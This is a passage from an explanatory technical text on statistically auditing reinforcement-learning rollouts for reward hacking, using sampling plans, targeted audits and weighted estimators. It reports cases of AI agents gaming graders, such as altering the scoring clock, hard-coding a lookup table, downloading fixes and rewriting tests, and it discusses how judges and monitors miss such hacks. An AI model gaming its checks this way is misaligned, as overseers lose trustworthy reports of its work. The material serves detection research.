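In Dodge and Romig's scheme, called rectifying inspection, inspectors check every remaining piece of a rejected lot and correct or replace the defective ones. A larger sample can therefore reduce the total number of pieces inspected. In one of their examples, the lot has 1,000 pieces, the usual defect rate is 0.45%, and the plan must accept a lot that is 3% defective no more than 10% of the time. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed (*c* = 0) meets this requirement but rejects 29% of lots with the usual defect rate, so inspectors check an average of 340 pieces per lot. A sample of 170 with up to two defects allowed (*c* = 2) rejects only 4% of these lots, which lowers the average to 205.

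The same thing happens in the running example, on a larger scale. If the true share is 0.1% and every rejection leads to a full check, the plan with 598 audits requires about 18,300 readings per batch on average, compared with about 3,300 for the plan with 1,831 audits.

Full checking of rejected batches also limits the average share of hacks that remain after inspection, however bad the incoming batches are. Good batches pass with few hacks in them, and the auditors reject and clean nearly all of the very bad ones, so the average is highest for batches in between. For the plan with 598 audits, it peaks at 0.06%, when the incoming share is about 0.17%. Dodge and Romig call this peak the average outgoing quality limit. Their calculation assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect, which is a strong assumption here because checking the rest of a rejected batch means reading 39,402 more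 rollouts, which would take over 6,500 hours.

A laboratory can't do this repetition by hand, but it may be able to automate it. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits coding benchmarks, where each trial is one agent's attempt at a task. A language-model agent reads a trial that passed the official tests and looks for a requirement that the program violates. It then writes a test for that requirement, which the benchmark's reference solution must pass and the trial's program must fail. A second agent checks that the task asked for the tested behaviour. A test that meets these conditions is called a witness.

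Yao and colleagues ran this audit on 4,487 passing trials from five benchmarks, and it refuted 34.4% of them. They also built a version that takes less work, because trials for the same task often fail in the same way. It first adds tests for requirements that the official suite visibly leaves untested. Then it audits one random trial in depth, runs any witness on all the remaining trials for that task, and removes those that fail before drawing the next one. Rerunning a witness takes almost no work compared with writing one, so when trials share failures, the number of in-depth audits approaches the number of distinct defects.

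On the three benchmarks with enough trials, the cheaper version with three rounds per task found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost. Without the random audits, the tests written in advance would have found only 13.4%. But only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations matched the full audit's findings. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to ambiguous task descriptions, because the cheaper version runs a doubtful test on every trial without judging each failure afresh. These figures compare one automatic audit with another, so they don't measure how often either is right. A laboratory that withdrew reward from everything a witness rejected could easily punish correct work.

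In the running example, 594 random audits would find about three hacks, nearly always on different prompts. If the eight hacks on a prompt all fail the same test, running the new tests on the other rollouts would raise the total to about 23. The remaining 177 or so are on prompts where the audits found no hack. Replaying tests therefore catches repeats of a known failure with little extra work, but the auditors still have to find the first example of each failure. A check for an exploit that works everywhere, such as a rewritten test file, would cover more hacks because the laboratory could run it on every prompt.

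### Tightening and loosening the rules

Acceptance plans treat each batch separately, although a run of rejections is a sign that something has changed. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, links successive lots with switching rules:

- Inspection starts at the normal level and becomes tightened when inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row.
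- It returns to normal after five consecutive acceptances.
- After ten acceptances with few enough defects in the samples, it may move to a reduced level, provided that production is steady. One rejection, or irregular production, ends the reduction.
- If inspectors reject five lots in total during a spell of tightened inspection, acceptance stops until someone has taken corrective action.

The standard's successor, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the cause of the defects to be corrected before inspection returns to normal. This is a good rule for verifiers too, because five clean lots after a hack may mean only that the audit samples missed further hacks by chance. A repaired test that now rejects the hack is direct evidence of a fix.

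Switching rules work badly if the underlying sampling plan rejects too many good lots. At a steady hacked share of 0.1%, the plan with 598 audits has a 74% chance of rejecting at least two of any five lots, so the laboratory would needlessly spend most of its time on tightened inspection. With 1,831 audits, the chance is 1.4%.

Reduced inspection is harder to justify in training because the military rule allows it only while production is steady, and training is meant to change the model. In a LeetCode environment where hacking appeared only after 80 to 100 steps, ten clean lots early in the run would have allowed the laboratory to reduce its audits shortly before it needed to increase them. Tightening inspection after failures still makes sense, but loosening it after successes probably doesn't unless the model has also stopped changing.

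The economic incentive in these rules applies better to verifiers. Dodge and Romig observed that rejected lots raised inspection costs, which gave managers a strong reason to find the fault in the manufacturing process. For the same reason, it helps if the team that maintains a verifier also bears the cost of its rejected batches.

### How often to audit when the share is rising

Suppose the hacked share starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten steps, and auditors read 60 random rollouts at each step. The number of hacks they can expect to find by step *T* is the sum of the expected numbers at each step:

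$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 60 \times 0.001 \times 2^{t/10}$$

The audits have a 95% chance of having found at least one hack once this sum reaches about 3, as in the rule of three. That happens at step 22, after 1,320 audits, when the share is 0.46%. If the share had stayed at 0.1%, it would have taken 50 steps.

For a share that doubles every *d* steps and *m* audits per step, a convenient approximation gives the share at the time of detection:

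$$p_{\text{detect}} \approx p_{\text{start}} + \frac{3\ln 2}{m\,d}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the starting share. It halves if the laboratory doubles its audits, and it doubles if hacking spreads twice as fast. With 120 audits per step, the laboratory detects the hacking at step 15, when the share is 0.28%. With 30, it detects the hacking at step 30, when the share is 0.8%. Each doubling of the audits therefore brings detection forward by only seven or eight steps, though it prevents a good deal of training on hacks.

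Saving up audits for larger, less frequent batches makes less difference than one might expect. Reading 600 rollouts at every tenth step gives a 70% chance of detection by step 10 and 97% by step 20, compared with 59% and 93% for reading 60 at every step. Batching does slightly better at those steps because more of the reading happens later, when the share of hacks is higher. But its chance of detection is still 70% at step 19, when auditing every step would have reached 91%, so infrequent audits are mainly a problem if hacking can grow quickly between them.

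If the share of hacks had stayed at 0.1%, the same 1,320 audits would still have had a 73% chance of finding at least one, so a first hack doesn't show that the share is rising. To detect a rise, the laboratory has to keep counting hacks after the first and compare the count with the expected number, which usually means looking at the results many times.

### Looking at the results many times

The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval holds only if the laboratory fixes the number of audits in advance. Suppose that the true share of hacks is 0.1%, and that someone recalculates a 95% lower limit after every audit and raises the alarm if it exceeds 0.1%. The alarm goes off if the first hack arrives by audit 51, the second by audit 355, the third by audit 818 or the fourth by audit 1,366. Each of these events has a chance of about 5% on its own, but the chance that at least one of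 them happens is about 13%, and it keeps growing with further audits.

Stopping when the results look good causes the opposite error. A laboratory that audits until its upper limit drops below some target will too often report a limit below the true share.

Confidence sequences solve both problems. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each audit, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true share. The laboratory can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. The method relies on Wald's result that if a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio against it has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20.

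To build the sequence, the laboratory spreads its bets over the possible shares with a weighting *w*, such as one of the beta distributions used earlier as priors. After *n* audits with *k* hacks, it calculates for every candidate share *p*:

$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\,w(q)\,dq}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the average probability of the results under the weighting, and its denominator is their probability if the share is *p*. The interval contains every *p* for which the ratio has never reached 20. If the true share is *p*, the ratio has an expected value of 1 after each audit, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

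This freedom makes the intervals wider. With the Beta(1, 199) weighting, 598 clean audits give an upper limit of 0.73%, compared with 0.50% for a sample size fixed in advance. Reaching 0.50% takes 947 clean audits. With the uniform weighting, the upper limit after 598 clean audits is 1.6%. A poor choice of weighting therefore widens the interval, but the 95% guarantee still holds, which is an advantage over a Bayesian interval from a badly chosen prior.

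The guarantee assumes that the share stays the same while the sequence runs. In the example with the doubling share, the average over the first 22 steps is 0.24%, about half the share at step 22, so an interval based on all the audits would describe a mixture of old and new models. Starting a new sequence at each checkpoint keeps the results closer to the current model, but each new sequence begins with no data and has its own 5% chance of error. At 60 audits per step, it would take 16 steps to bring the upper limit back to 0.5%, even if the audits find no hacks.

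## Which outputs to audit first: reward, uncertainty and disagreement

The plans so far draw rollouts at random, and in the running example they need 598 audits for a 95% chance of finding a hack. If the auditors draw only from the 2,000 rollouts that the model judge flagged, they need 49. But the judge did not flag 80 of the 200 hacks, so auditors who read every flagged rollout and nothing else will still miss 40% of the hacks.

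### Precision and capture

The precision of a signal for choosing rollouts is the fraction of the selected rollouts that are hacks. Its capture, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the fraction of all hacks that it selects. The judge's flags have a precision of 6% and a capture of 60%.

Precision determines how many outputs auditors must read to find a first hack, because it replaces *p* in the detection formula. Capture limits how many hacks the audits can ever find.

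A signal's precision also depends on how common hacks are. Write *t* for its capture and *u* for the share of correct accepted rollouts that it selects by mistake:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+u(1-p)}$$

The judge in the example flags 1,880 of the 39,800 correct rollouts, so *u* is 4.7%. If half of the accepted rollouts were hacks, the same judge would have a precision of 93% instead of 6%.

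In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested two judges on an OpenAI training run in which two hacks had spread to nearly every coding environment. The judges had precisions of 77% and 81%, which the researchers attributed to how widespread the hacks were. A laboratory where only 0.5% of outputs are hacked should expect much lower precision.

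Hacks that common hardly need targeting. If 20% of accepted rollouts are hacks, 14 random audits have a 95% chance of finding one. OpenAI's researchers detected the first of the two hacks at the same time as the judge, but the judge detected the second before they did.

### High or suddenly rising reward

Many environments give a graded reward, such as one that grows with the number of hidden tests a program passes. An exploit can score far above legitimate work, so the highest scores are an obvious place to look. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, one of which required writing a C compiler from scratch. One agent ran an existing compiler over the public test programs and stored the results in a lookup table. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

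Zarov and colleagues audited their run every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They took the three best sessions in each environment, at most 441 per round, then rebuilt the submitted work from the edit log and checked what it did. They also searched every session for signatures of known tricks, such as commands that read the grader's files or download code from a hosting site.

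Top scores often came from hacks. In one coding environment, network downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores, so auditing the perfect scores would have found these hacks with a precision of 58%. In an environment for writing graphics drivers, the three best sessions scored 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. About 80% of each of the top three scores came from a function that always reported failure, which was the expected result in 93% of the function's visible test cases.

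A hack that earns only a moderate score won't appear among the highest-scoring sessions. In another environment, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74 points, three quarters of the best honest score. Zarov and colleagues look for such hacks by checking whether many sessions end on exactly the same score, as 53 of 225 did here.

Signature searches cover every session, but they find only tricks that someone has thought to list. In some environments, the code's version history contained the official fix. After the researchers removed it from one environment, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead, which a search for suspicious version-control commands would have missed. The audit method that Zarov and colleagues describe led to many of their 305 fixes, but it includes no random sample, so the share of failures it catches is unknown.

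Monetary-unit sampling is a compromise between auditing only the largest items and giving every item the same chance of selection. *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) defines it as a method that treats each unit of money as a sampling unit. The auditor draws a pound at random from the total and examines the invoice that contains it, so she is 100 times as likely to examine a £50,000 invoice as a £500 one. The detection formula still works, with *p* as the share of the total value that is false. If fictitious invoices make up 1% of the total value, 299 draws have a 95% chance of selecting at least one, whether that value is in one large invoice or hundreds of small ones.

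The same method works for graded rewards. Suppose the compiler environment produced 999 honest sessions averaging 100 points, plus the lookup table with 1,247. The table earned 1.2% of all the points, so 100 draws in proportion to reward have a 71% chance of selecting it, compared with 10% for 100 sessions drawn with equal probability. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) adds that auditors who can predict the errors accurately should draw items in proportion to value multiplied by predicted error. For rollouts, a model judge could supply the prediction.

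A pass-or-fail reward gives no such ranking. All 40,000 accepted rollouts in the running example earned a reward of 1, so sampling in proportion to reward is the same as sampling at random. The laboratory has to rank them by something else, such as the number of accepted rollouts on the same prompt, which Li and colleagues use to correct training. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, looks for trajectories that earned unusually high reward with little work. It examined 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. That count excludes ordinary mistakes that the verifier accepted, which are hacks under the definition used here. A signal based on effort would tend to miss them too, since an honest attempt with a bug can take as much work as a correct one.

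Auditors can also look for a sudden rise in acceptance when rewards are pass-or-fail. If the verifier accepts none of a prompt's 16 rollouts at one checkpoint and eight soon afterwards, the model has learned either to solve the task or to get around the test. Moya and colleagues proved that the reward can't show which, but an auditor can often tell by reading one or two of the newly accepted transcripts. This signal misses hacks that were present from the start or that spread slowly.

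### Uncertainty, and errors made with confidence

Some verifiers report a confidence level with each verdict, and auditors can start with the accepted outputs that have the lowest confidence. Suppose a verifier gives 36,000 of its accepted rollouts a 99.9% probability of being correct and the other 4,000 a probability of 95.9%. If these probabilities match the real frequencies, the first group contains about 36 hacks and the second about 164. Auditing only the second group would give a precision of 4.1% and a capture of 82%.

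This method works poorly for hacks, because a verifier usually accepts a hack when its check doesn't cover the part that is wrong. For example, a test that a rollout has rewritten to return True passes with no sign of uncertainty. The trained model's confidence in its own answer has a similar problem, since the model produces a hack more confidently the longer the hack earns reward.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of a confident error by a model judge. An agent told to speed up a program instead altered the clock the scoring script used, so the program seemed to take a thousandth of the time. The judge scored the transcript 0 out of 10 for hacking and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Auditors who read only transcripts with middling scores would miss this one. They would also have few transcripts to read, because the judges METR tested rarely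 gave scores between 0 and 10.

Running a judge several times and counting the votes gives a finer score than a single run. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their filings, used these votes to select passages for people to check, but also included some with no positive votes. Of 2,000 passages, the models classified 223 as positive. Another 37 were classified as negative but had at least one positive vote, and the remaining 1,740 had none. People checked more than half of each of the first two groups (120 and 21 passages) and 3% of the third (59 passages). The third sample was small, but it was the only one that could reveal positives that every vote had missed.

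Whatever method a judge uses to score rollouts, the laboratory has to choose a threshold above which it flags them. The table illustrates this choice with invented scores that fit the running example.

| Rollouts above the threshold | Hacks among them | Precision | Capture | Audits for a 95% chance of finding a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 12% | 30% | 24 |
| 2,000 | 120 | 6% | 60% | 49 |
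| 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 80% | 149 |
| 40,000 (all accepted) | 200 | 0.5% | 100% | 598 |

Moving the threshold trades precision against capture, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling hacks from correct work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, took up to 64 votes per solution and found that the gains from extra votes levelled off. More votes give a more accurate estimate of how often the judge would reject an output, but a hack that it would reject only one time in ten stays near the bottom of the list.

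### Disagreement between the verifier and the judge

The verifier and the model judge disagree on every flagged rollout. Flags are a good signal if the two checkers fail on different outputs. For example, a unit test checks only certain inputs, while a judge that reads the whole transcript may detect that the program is written to fit exactly those inputs.

METR released a dataset called MALT in October 2025, partly to measure how reliable such judges are. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model hacked the task without being told to. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the benign transcripts people had reviewed, the best judge caught 87% of the hacks. If the judge in the running example did as well, it would flag 174 of the 200 hacks, along with 1,990 correct rollouts. Its precision would still be 8%, but it would miss 26 hacks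 instead of 80.

The 87% figure is probably optimistic. METR found its hacks partly through unusual scores, keyword searches and automatic classification, so the test leaves out hacks that escape all of these methods. The sample is also small, at about a hundred hacks, which gives a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. METR reports that in its own evaluations the judges missed a few obvious hacks, which it discovered in other ways.

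MALT also contains 8,229 transcripts that nobody had reviewed carefully. METR presumed they were benign because it had detected nothing wrong in them, and a laboratory makes the same presumption when it treats unflagged rollouts as correct. Based on the reviewed transcripts, METR expects about 490 (6%) of the benign labels to be wrong. Some of these errors will involve behaviour other than hacking, such as giving up early, but if a fifth were hacks, the unreviewed transcripts would contain about as many hacks as METR had found in the whole dataset.

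Disagreement can't reveal errors that the verifier and the judge share. If the answer key is wrong and both use it, they will accept the same wrong answer. They can also misread an ambiguous task in the same way, especially if both are language models with similar training.

A judge can have high general accuracy and still have this problem. If the verifier in the running example never rejects a right output, it rejected 60,000 of the batch's 60,200 wrong outputs and accepted the other 200, which are the hacks. A judge that caught 90% of the 60,000 but none of the hacks would still catch 89.7% of all wrong outputs. To measure the judge's capture, the laboratory has to test it on wrong outputs that the verifier accepted.

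How the unflagged hacks are distributed across prompts also matters. If the judge catches each hack independently with a probability of 60%, nearly every affected prompt will have at least one flagged hack among its eight. Auditors who read all the flagged rollouts, and then the other accepted rollouts on any prompt where they found a hack, would find almost all 200. But the judge might instead flag all the hacks on 15 prompts and none on the other ten, perhaps because those ten have a type of bug it can't detect. It would still catch 60% of the hacks, but following up on its flags would not lead auditors to the remaining 80.

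One way to reduce the overlap is to give the judge information that the verifier doesn't have. In the OpenAI experiment, a GPT-4o judge that saw only the agent's actions and outputs caught 60% of the cases of the two widespread hacks. The same model with the same prompt caught 95% when it could also read the agent's reasoning. In METR's tests, hiding the reasoning made little difference to detection, but few of the hack transcripts had visible reasoning to hide. The 95% figure covers only two hacks that Baker and colleagues already knew about and could find with a text search. They hadn't come across many hacks that their judge missed, but they had not yet looked systematically.

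Another way is to use a second signal that relies on different evidence. METR's judge missed the altered clock, but a program that suddenly runs a thousand times faster should stand out in a list of scores. A laboratory should therefore choose a second signal by how many hacks it would catch that the first missed, because it could catch a large share of all hacks simply by finding the same ones as the first.

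### Asking for a specific objection

Nie and colleagues improved the judge itself, reasoning that it is easier to check whether a particular step is wrong than to decide whether a whole solution is right. A language model first splits a solution into parts, splits those parts again, and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. A second model, the validator, then receives one proposed error at a time, with the full problem and solution, and judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest fraction of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error received.

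They designed this method for reviewers looking for rare valid solutions among many invalid ones. Those reviewers read what the judge passes, whereas spot auditors read what it rejects. The results still apply to audits, because an invalid solution that the judge passes wastes a reviewer's time in their setting and is an unflagged hack in an audit. At thresholds that wrongly rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, the method passed 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, on average over three mathematics benchmarks. Further training of the validator raised the reduction to 57%.

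The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected at the 5% limit, which corresponds to capture. All figures are for gpt-oss-120b.

| Benchmark | Voting on the whole solution | Specific objections | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

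These figures are somewhat optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation, so a laboratory that set its threshold in advance could exceed the 5% limit or catch fewer errors. On Putnam100, the valid solutions are official and the invalid ones come from language models. The trained validator's training data included similar Putnam solutions, so it may have partly learned to recognise the official style. That could help explain why training improved results so much more on Putnam100 than on the other two benchmarks.

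Nie and colleagues also applied the method, using stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and in each one found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, the method found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. It is therefore risky to treat agreement among several AI reviewers as evidence that an output is correct.

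A specific objection also shows auditors where to look. Checking one suspicious step should take much less time than checking a whole solution. If the objection is mistaken, the auditor should keep checking, because the rollout could still be a hack for another reason.

### Comparing checkpoints

The signals described so far rank rollouts from a single batch. Some hacks are hard to see within one batch because each output looks normal. If every answer ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more, an auditor reading the latest batch has little reason to suspect that training has rewarded the phrase. The change is obvious if she compares these answers with ones from early in the run.

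In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in runs where a language model set the reward by scoring answers against a list of criteria. They added a bonus for a known feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and recorded the score with and without the bonus. This let them date the onset of hacking to the point where the two scores diverged and the feature became common in high-scoring answers. In the six runs where the model being trained learned to exploit the bonus, the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

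They then tested whether automatic detectors could find the onset from the training log, without access to the separate scores. A simple monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step by itself. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, as did a version that was also given the reward. An agent that compared steps and counted how often suspicious patterns occurred detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. The agent also read far more of the log, so comparing steps may not fully explain its better results.

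A detector that looks at more than one checkpoint can still get the onset of hacking wrong. In an early trial, a version of the agent built on a different model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that the model in training was hacking, but it reported the onset as step 631, the end of the run, when the hacking had begun around step 116. Wang and colleagues warn that such an alert can be worded confidently and still give the wrong timing. A laboratory that used the reported onset to choose a checkpoint to return to would keep about 500 steps of training on hacks.

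They recommend that human auditors proceed as follows:

1. Identify a candidate hack, for example by comparing early and late outputs.
2. Measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints.
3. Find the interval in which it rises, and read more outputs from that part of the run.
4. Report the onset with evidence from before, during and after the rise.

The first step, discovering the hack, is the hardest. Wang and colleagues had five of their own team label 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the labels on average. But the labellers knew which feature to look for, so this shows that people can recognise a hack once someone has described it, not that they would have discovered it. The hacks were also mostly phrases and formats, which are easy to count. A subtle bug that spreads through the programs a model writes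 would be much harder to track.

Starting with widely spaced checkpoints saves a lot of reading. In a 600-step run, an auditor can find when a hack became more common by reading about 19 checkpoints, checking every fiftieth step and then repeatedly halving the interval where the rise occurs. But while a hack is still rare, a few dozen rollouts per checkpoint will usually contain no examples of it, so reading alone will make the hack seem to start later than it did. If the hack leaves a recognisable trace, a text search of every rollout can find the first occurrence.

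The comparison requires early rollouts, which a laboratory won't have if it stores only the latest or highest-scoring outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends logging every rollout in full, with each component of its reward, so that people can ask new questions about old runs.

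## How targeted audits distort the error rate, and how weighting corrects it

Suppose the laboratory splits 600 audits evenly, drawing 300 random rollouts from the 2,000 that the model judge flagged and 300 from the 38,000 that it didn't. On average, the auditors would find about 18 hacks among the flagged rollouts and 0.6 among the others. Dividing 18.6 by 600 gives a naive rate of 3.1%, about six times the true hacked share of 0.5%. More audits with the same split wouldn't correct this, because the naive rate would converge on 3.1%. The laboratory can get an unbiased estimate from these audits if it knows each rollout's probability of being sampled.

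### Where the bias comes from

The inclusion probability of rollout *i*, written πᵢ, is the chance, fixed by the audit design, that the auditors read it. With the even split it is 300/2,000, or 15%, for a flagged rollout and 300/38,000, or 0.79%, for an unflagged one. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the rollout is a hack and 0 if it isn't. In a large audit, the naive rate tends to:

$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i y_i}{\sum_i \pi_i} = p + \frac{\text{Cov}(\pi, y)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

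The numerator on the left is the number of hacks the auditors should expect to find, since each hack adds its own chance of selection to the sum. The denominator is the expected number of audits. Dividing both by the batch size gives the mean of π times *y* and the mean of π. The right-hand side follows because the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance.

In the example, the mean inclusion probability is 0.015 and the covariance is 0.00039, so the bias is 2.6 percentage points. The average hack has a 9.3% chance of selection, compared with 1.5% for the average rollout, so the naive rate is 6.2 times the true rate.

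The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the verifier assigns low confidence to 4,000 of the accepted rollouts, and the laboratory uses all 600 audits on those. If most hacks pass with high confidence, the low-confidence group might contain only eight of the 200 hacks. The auditors would find about one hack, and the naive rate would be 0.2%, less than half the true share.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, for cases where people audit the answers a model is least sure of. They asked eight models for their confidence on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. All eight were overconfident on average, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was almost 60 percentage points, so errors made with high confidence are common enough to matter.

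### Giving each group its true size

The simplest correction is to estimate the hacked share separately in each stratum, meaning each group that the laboratory defined before the audit, and then combine the results according to the groups' real sizes. If stratum *j* has *Nⱼ* of the batch's *N* rollouts, and the auditors find *hⱼ* hacks in *nⱼ* random audits, the stratified estimate is:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\cdot\frac{h_j}{n_j}$$

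Flagged rollouts are 5% of the batch and 6% of them are hacks, so they contribute 0.3 percentage points to the overall hack rate. Unflagged rollouts are the other 95% and 0.21% of them are hacks, so they contribute 0.2 points. Adding the two gives the true hack rate of 0.5%.

A real audit can't find 0.6 of a hack, though. If the auditors find 18 hacks among the flagged rollouts and none among the unflagged, the estimate is 0.30%. With one unflagged hack it is 0.62%, and with two it is 0.93%. The laboratory has a 53% chance of finding no unflagged hack and getting an estimate that is clearly too low. The estimator is unbiased because the higher results make up for this on average, but that doesn't help a laboratory that runs the audit only once.

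The correction works even with a poor judge. The strata will have similar hacked shares, so the laboratory gains little from stratifying, but random sampling within each stratum keeps the estimate unbiased. Choi and colleagues checked this on multiple-choice answers whose accuracy they already knew to be 80.54%. They used the model's badly calibrated confidence to define the strata and simulated 5,000 audits at each of several sample sizes. The average estimate almost exactly matched the known accuracy.

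Individual estimates varied more. With 200 labels divided equally among the strata, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points, compared with 2.46 when they divided the labels in proportion to the strata's sizes. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the equal division was worse than ignoring confidence altogether. In the running example the even split happens to do slightly better than random sampling, with a standard error of 0.26 points instead of 0.29, and it finds six times as many hacks. (How best to divide the budget is a separate calculation.)

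### Weighting each rollout

Some audit designs have no neat strata. If auditors draw rollouts in proportion to a graded reward or a judge's score, every rollout may have its own inclusion probability. The general correction comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. To estimate the number of hacks in the batch, add up the hacks in the audited sample, counting each one as 1/π:

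$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls 1/π the design weight, where π is a rollout's chance of selection. The weight can be read as the number of rollouts that each audited rollout represents. A flagged rollout with a 15% chance of selection represents 6.67 rollouts, and an unflagged rollout represents about 127.

A hack enters the sample with probability π and counts as 1/π when it does, so it counts as 1 on average, and the expected total equals the number of hacks. In the example, the sample contains on average 18 flagged hacks, which count as 6.67 each and add up to 120, and 0.63 unflagged hacks, which count as 127 each and add up to 80. The total is 200, or 0.5% of 40,000. When the strata have fixed sample sizes, as here, this estimate is the same as the stratified estimate.

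A common variant, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known batch size:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum y_i/\pi_i}{\sum 1/\pi_i}$$

The Horvitz-Thompson and ratio estimates differ when the number of audits is random, for example because a program tosses a weighted coin for each rollout. Suppose this selects 330 unflagged rollouts instead of the expected 300. The weights then add up to 43,800, although the batch holds 40,000 rollouts. If the auditors find 18 flagged hacks and one unflagged hack, the Horvitz-Thompson formula gives an estimate of 109% of the batch correct, while the ratio version gives 99.4%.

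The ratio version has a small bias that shrinks as the audit grows, but it works even when the laboratory knows the inclusion probabilities only up to a common factor. For the share of hacks, the two versions have nearly the same margin of error in this example, because most of the uncertainty comes from whether the sample includes an unflagged hack.

### When one hack counts as a thousand

Weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the laboratory trusts its judge and reads each unflagged rollout with a probability of only 0.001, or about 38 in total. There is a 92% chance that this sample includes none of the 80 unflagged hacks, which gives an estimate near 0.3%. In the other 8% of cases, the auditors find at least one hack. Each one found counts as 1,000, so the estimate jumps to about 2.8% or more. The estimates still average 0.5% over many audits, but any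 single estimate is unlikely to be close to that.

One remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 100, an unflagged hack counts as 100 instead of 1,000, so the estimate moves much less, but its average falls to 0.32%, which brings back some of the original bias. Estimators that also use the judge's prediction for every unaudited rollout can reduce the noise without bringing back the bias. The simplest remedy is to keep every inclusion probability from becoming so small.

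Large weights also magnify the auditors' mistakes. With the even split, mistaking one correct rollout in the unflagged group for a hack adds 127 hacks to the estimated total, or 0.32 percentage points to the estimated error rate. That is more than all the flagged hacks contribute together. A second auditor who can recheck only some of the reports should start with those that have the largest weights.

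### Outputs the audit could never reach

Weighting cannot correct for rollouts whose inclusion probability is zero. If the auditors read only flagged rollouts, they can establish that flagged hacks make up about 0.3% of the batch. Anywhere from none to all of the unflagged 95% could be hacks, so the overall hacked share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 95.3%. Choi and colleagues call limits of this kind identification bounds, to distinguish them from confidence intervals. Reading more flagged rollouts would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap between the bounds.

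The targeted audit alone can't rule out that 95% of the batch is hacked, even though nobody believes it. Auditors can get the missing evidence from a small random sample of unflagged rollouts. If they read 60 and find no hacks, the upper limit on the overall share of hacked rollouts drops from 95.3% to about 5%.

The same problem affects OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports on real software. The verifier is a set of tests that determines whether a model's fix passes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

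They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining seven had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the 75 tasks in the first two groups.

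The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 audited tasks. The other 362 had no chance of selection, so the audit alone shows only that between 82 and 444 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4% to 88.8%) are faulty. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower bound, because OpenAI selected tasks that were hard to pass, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes a task hard to pass. In the bias formula, the covariance is strongly positive.

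For hacks, the covariance would have the opposite sign. A task is easy if its tests are so weak that wrong fixes pass, so o3 would tend to solve it every time and the engineers would never review it. This review is therefore good evidence about wrong rejections but poor evidence about wrong acceptances. A random sample of 60 from the remaining 362 tasks would have covered both. If the engineers had found no faults in that sample, the upper bound would have fallen from 89% to about 20%.

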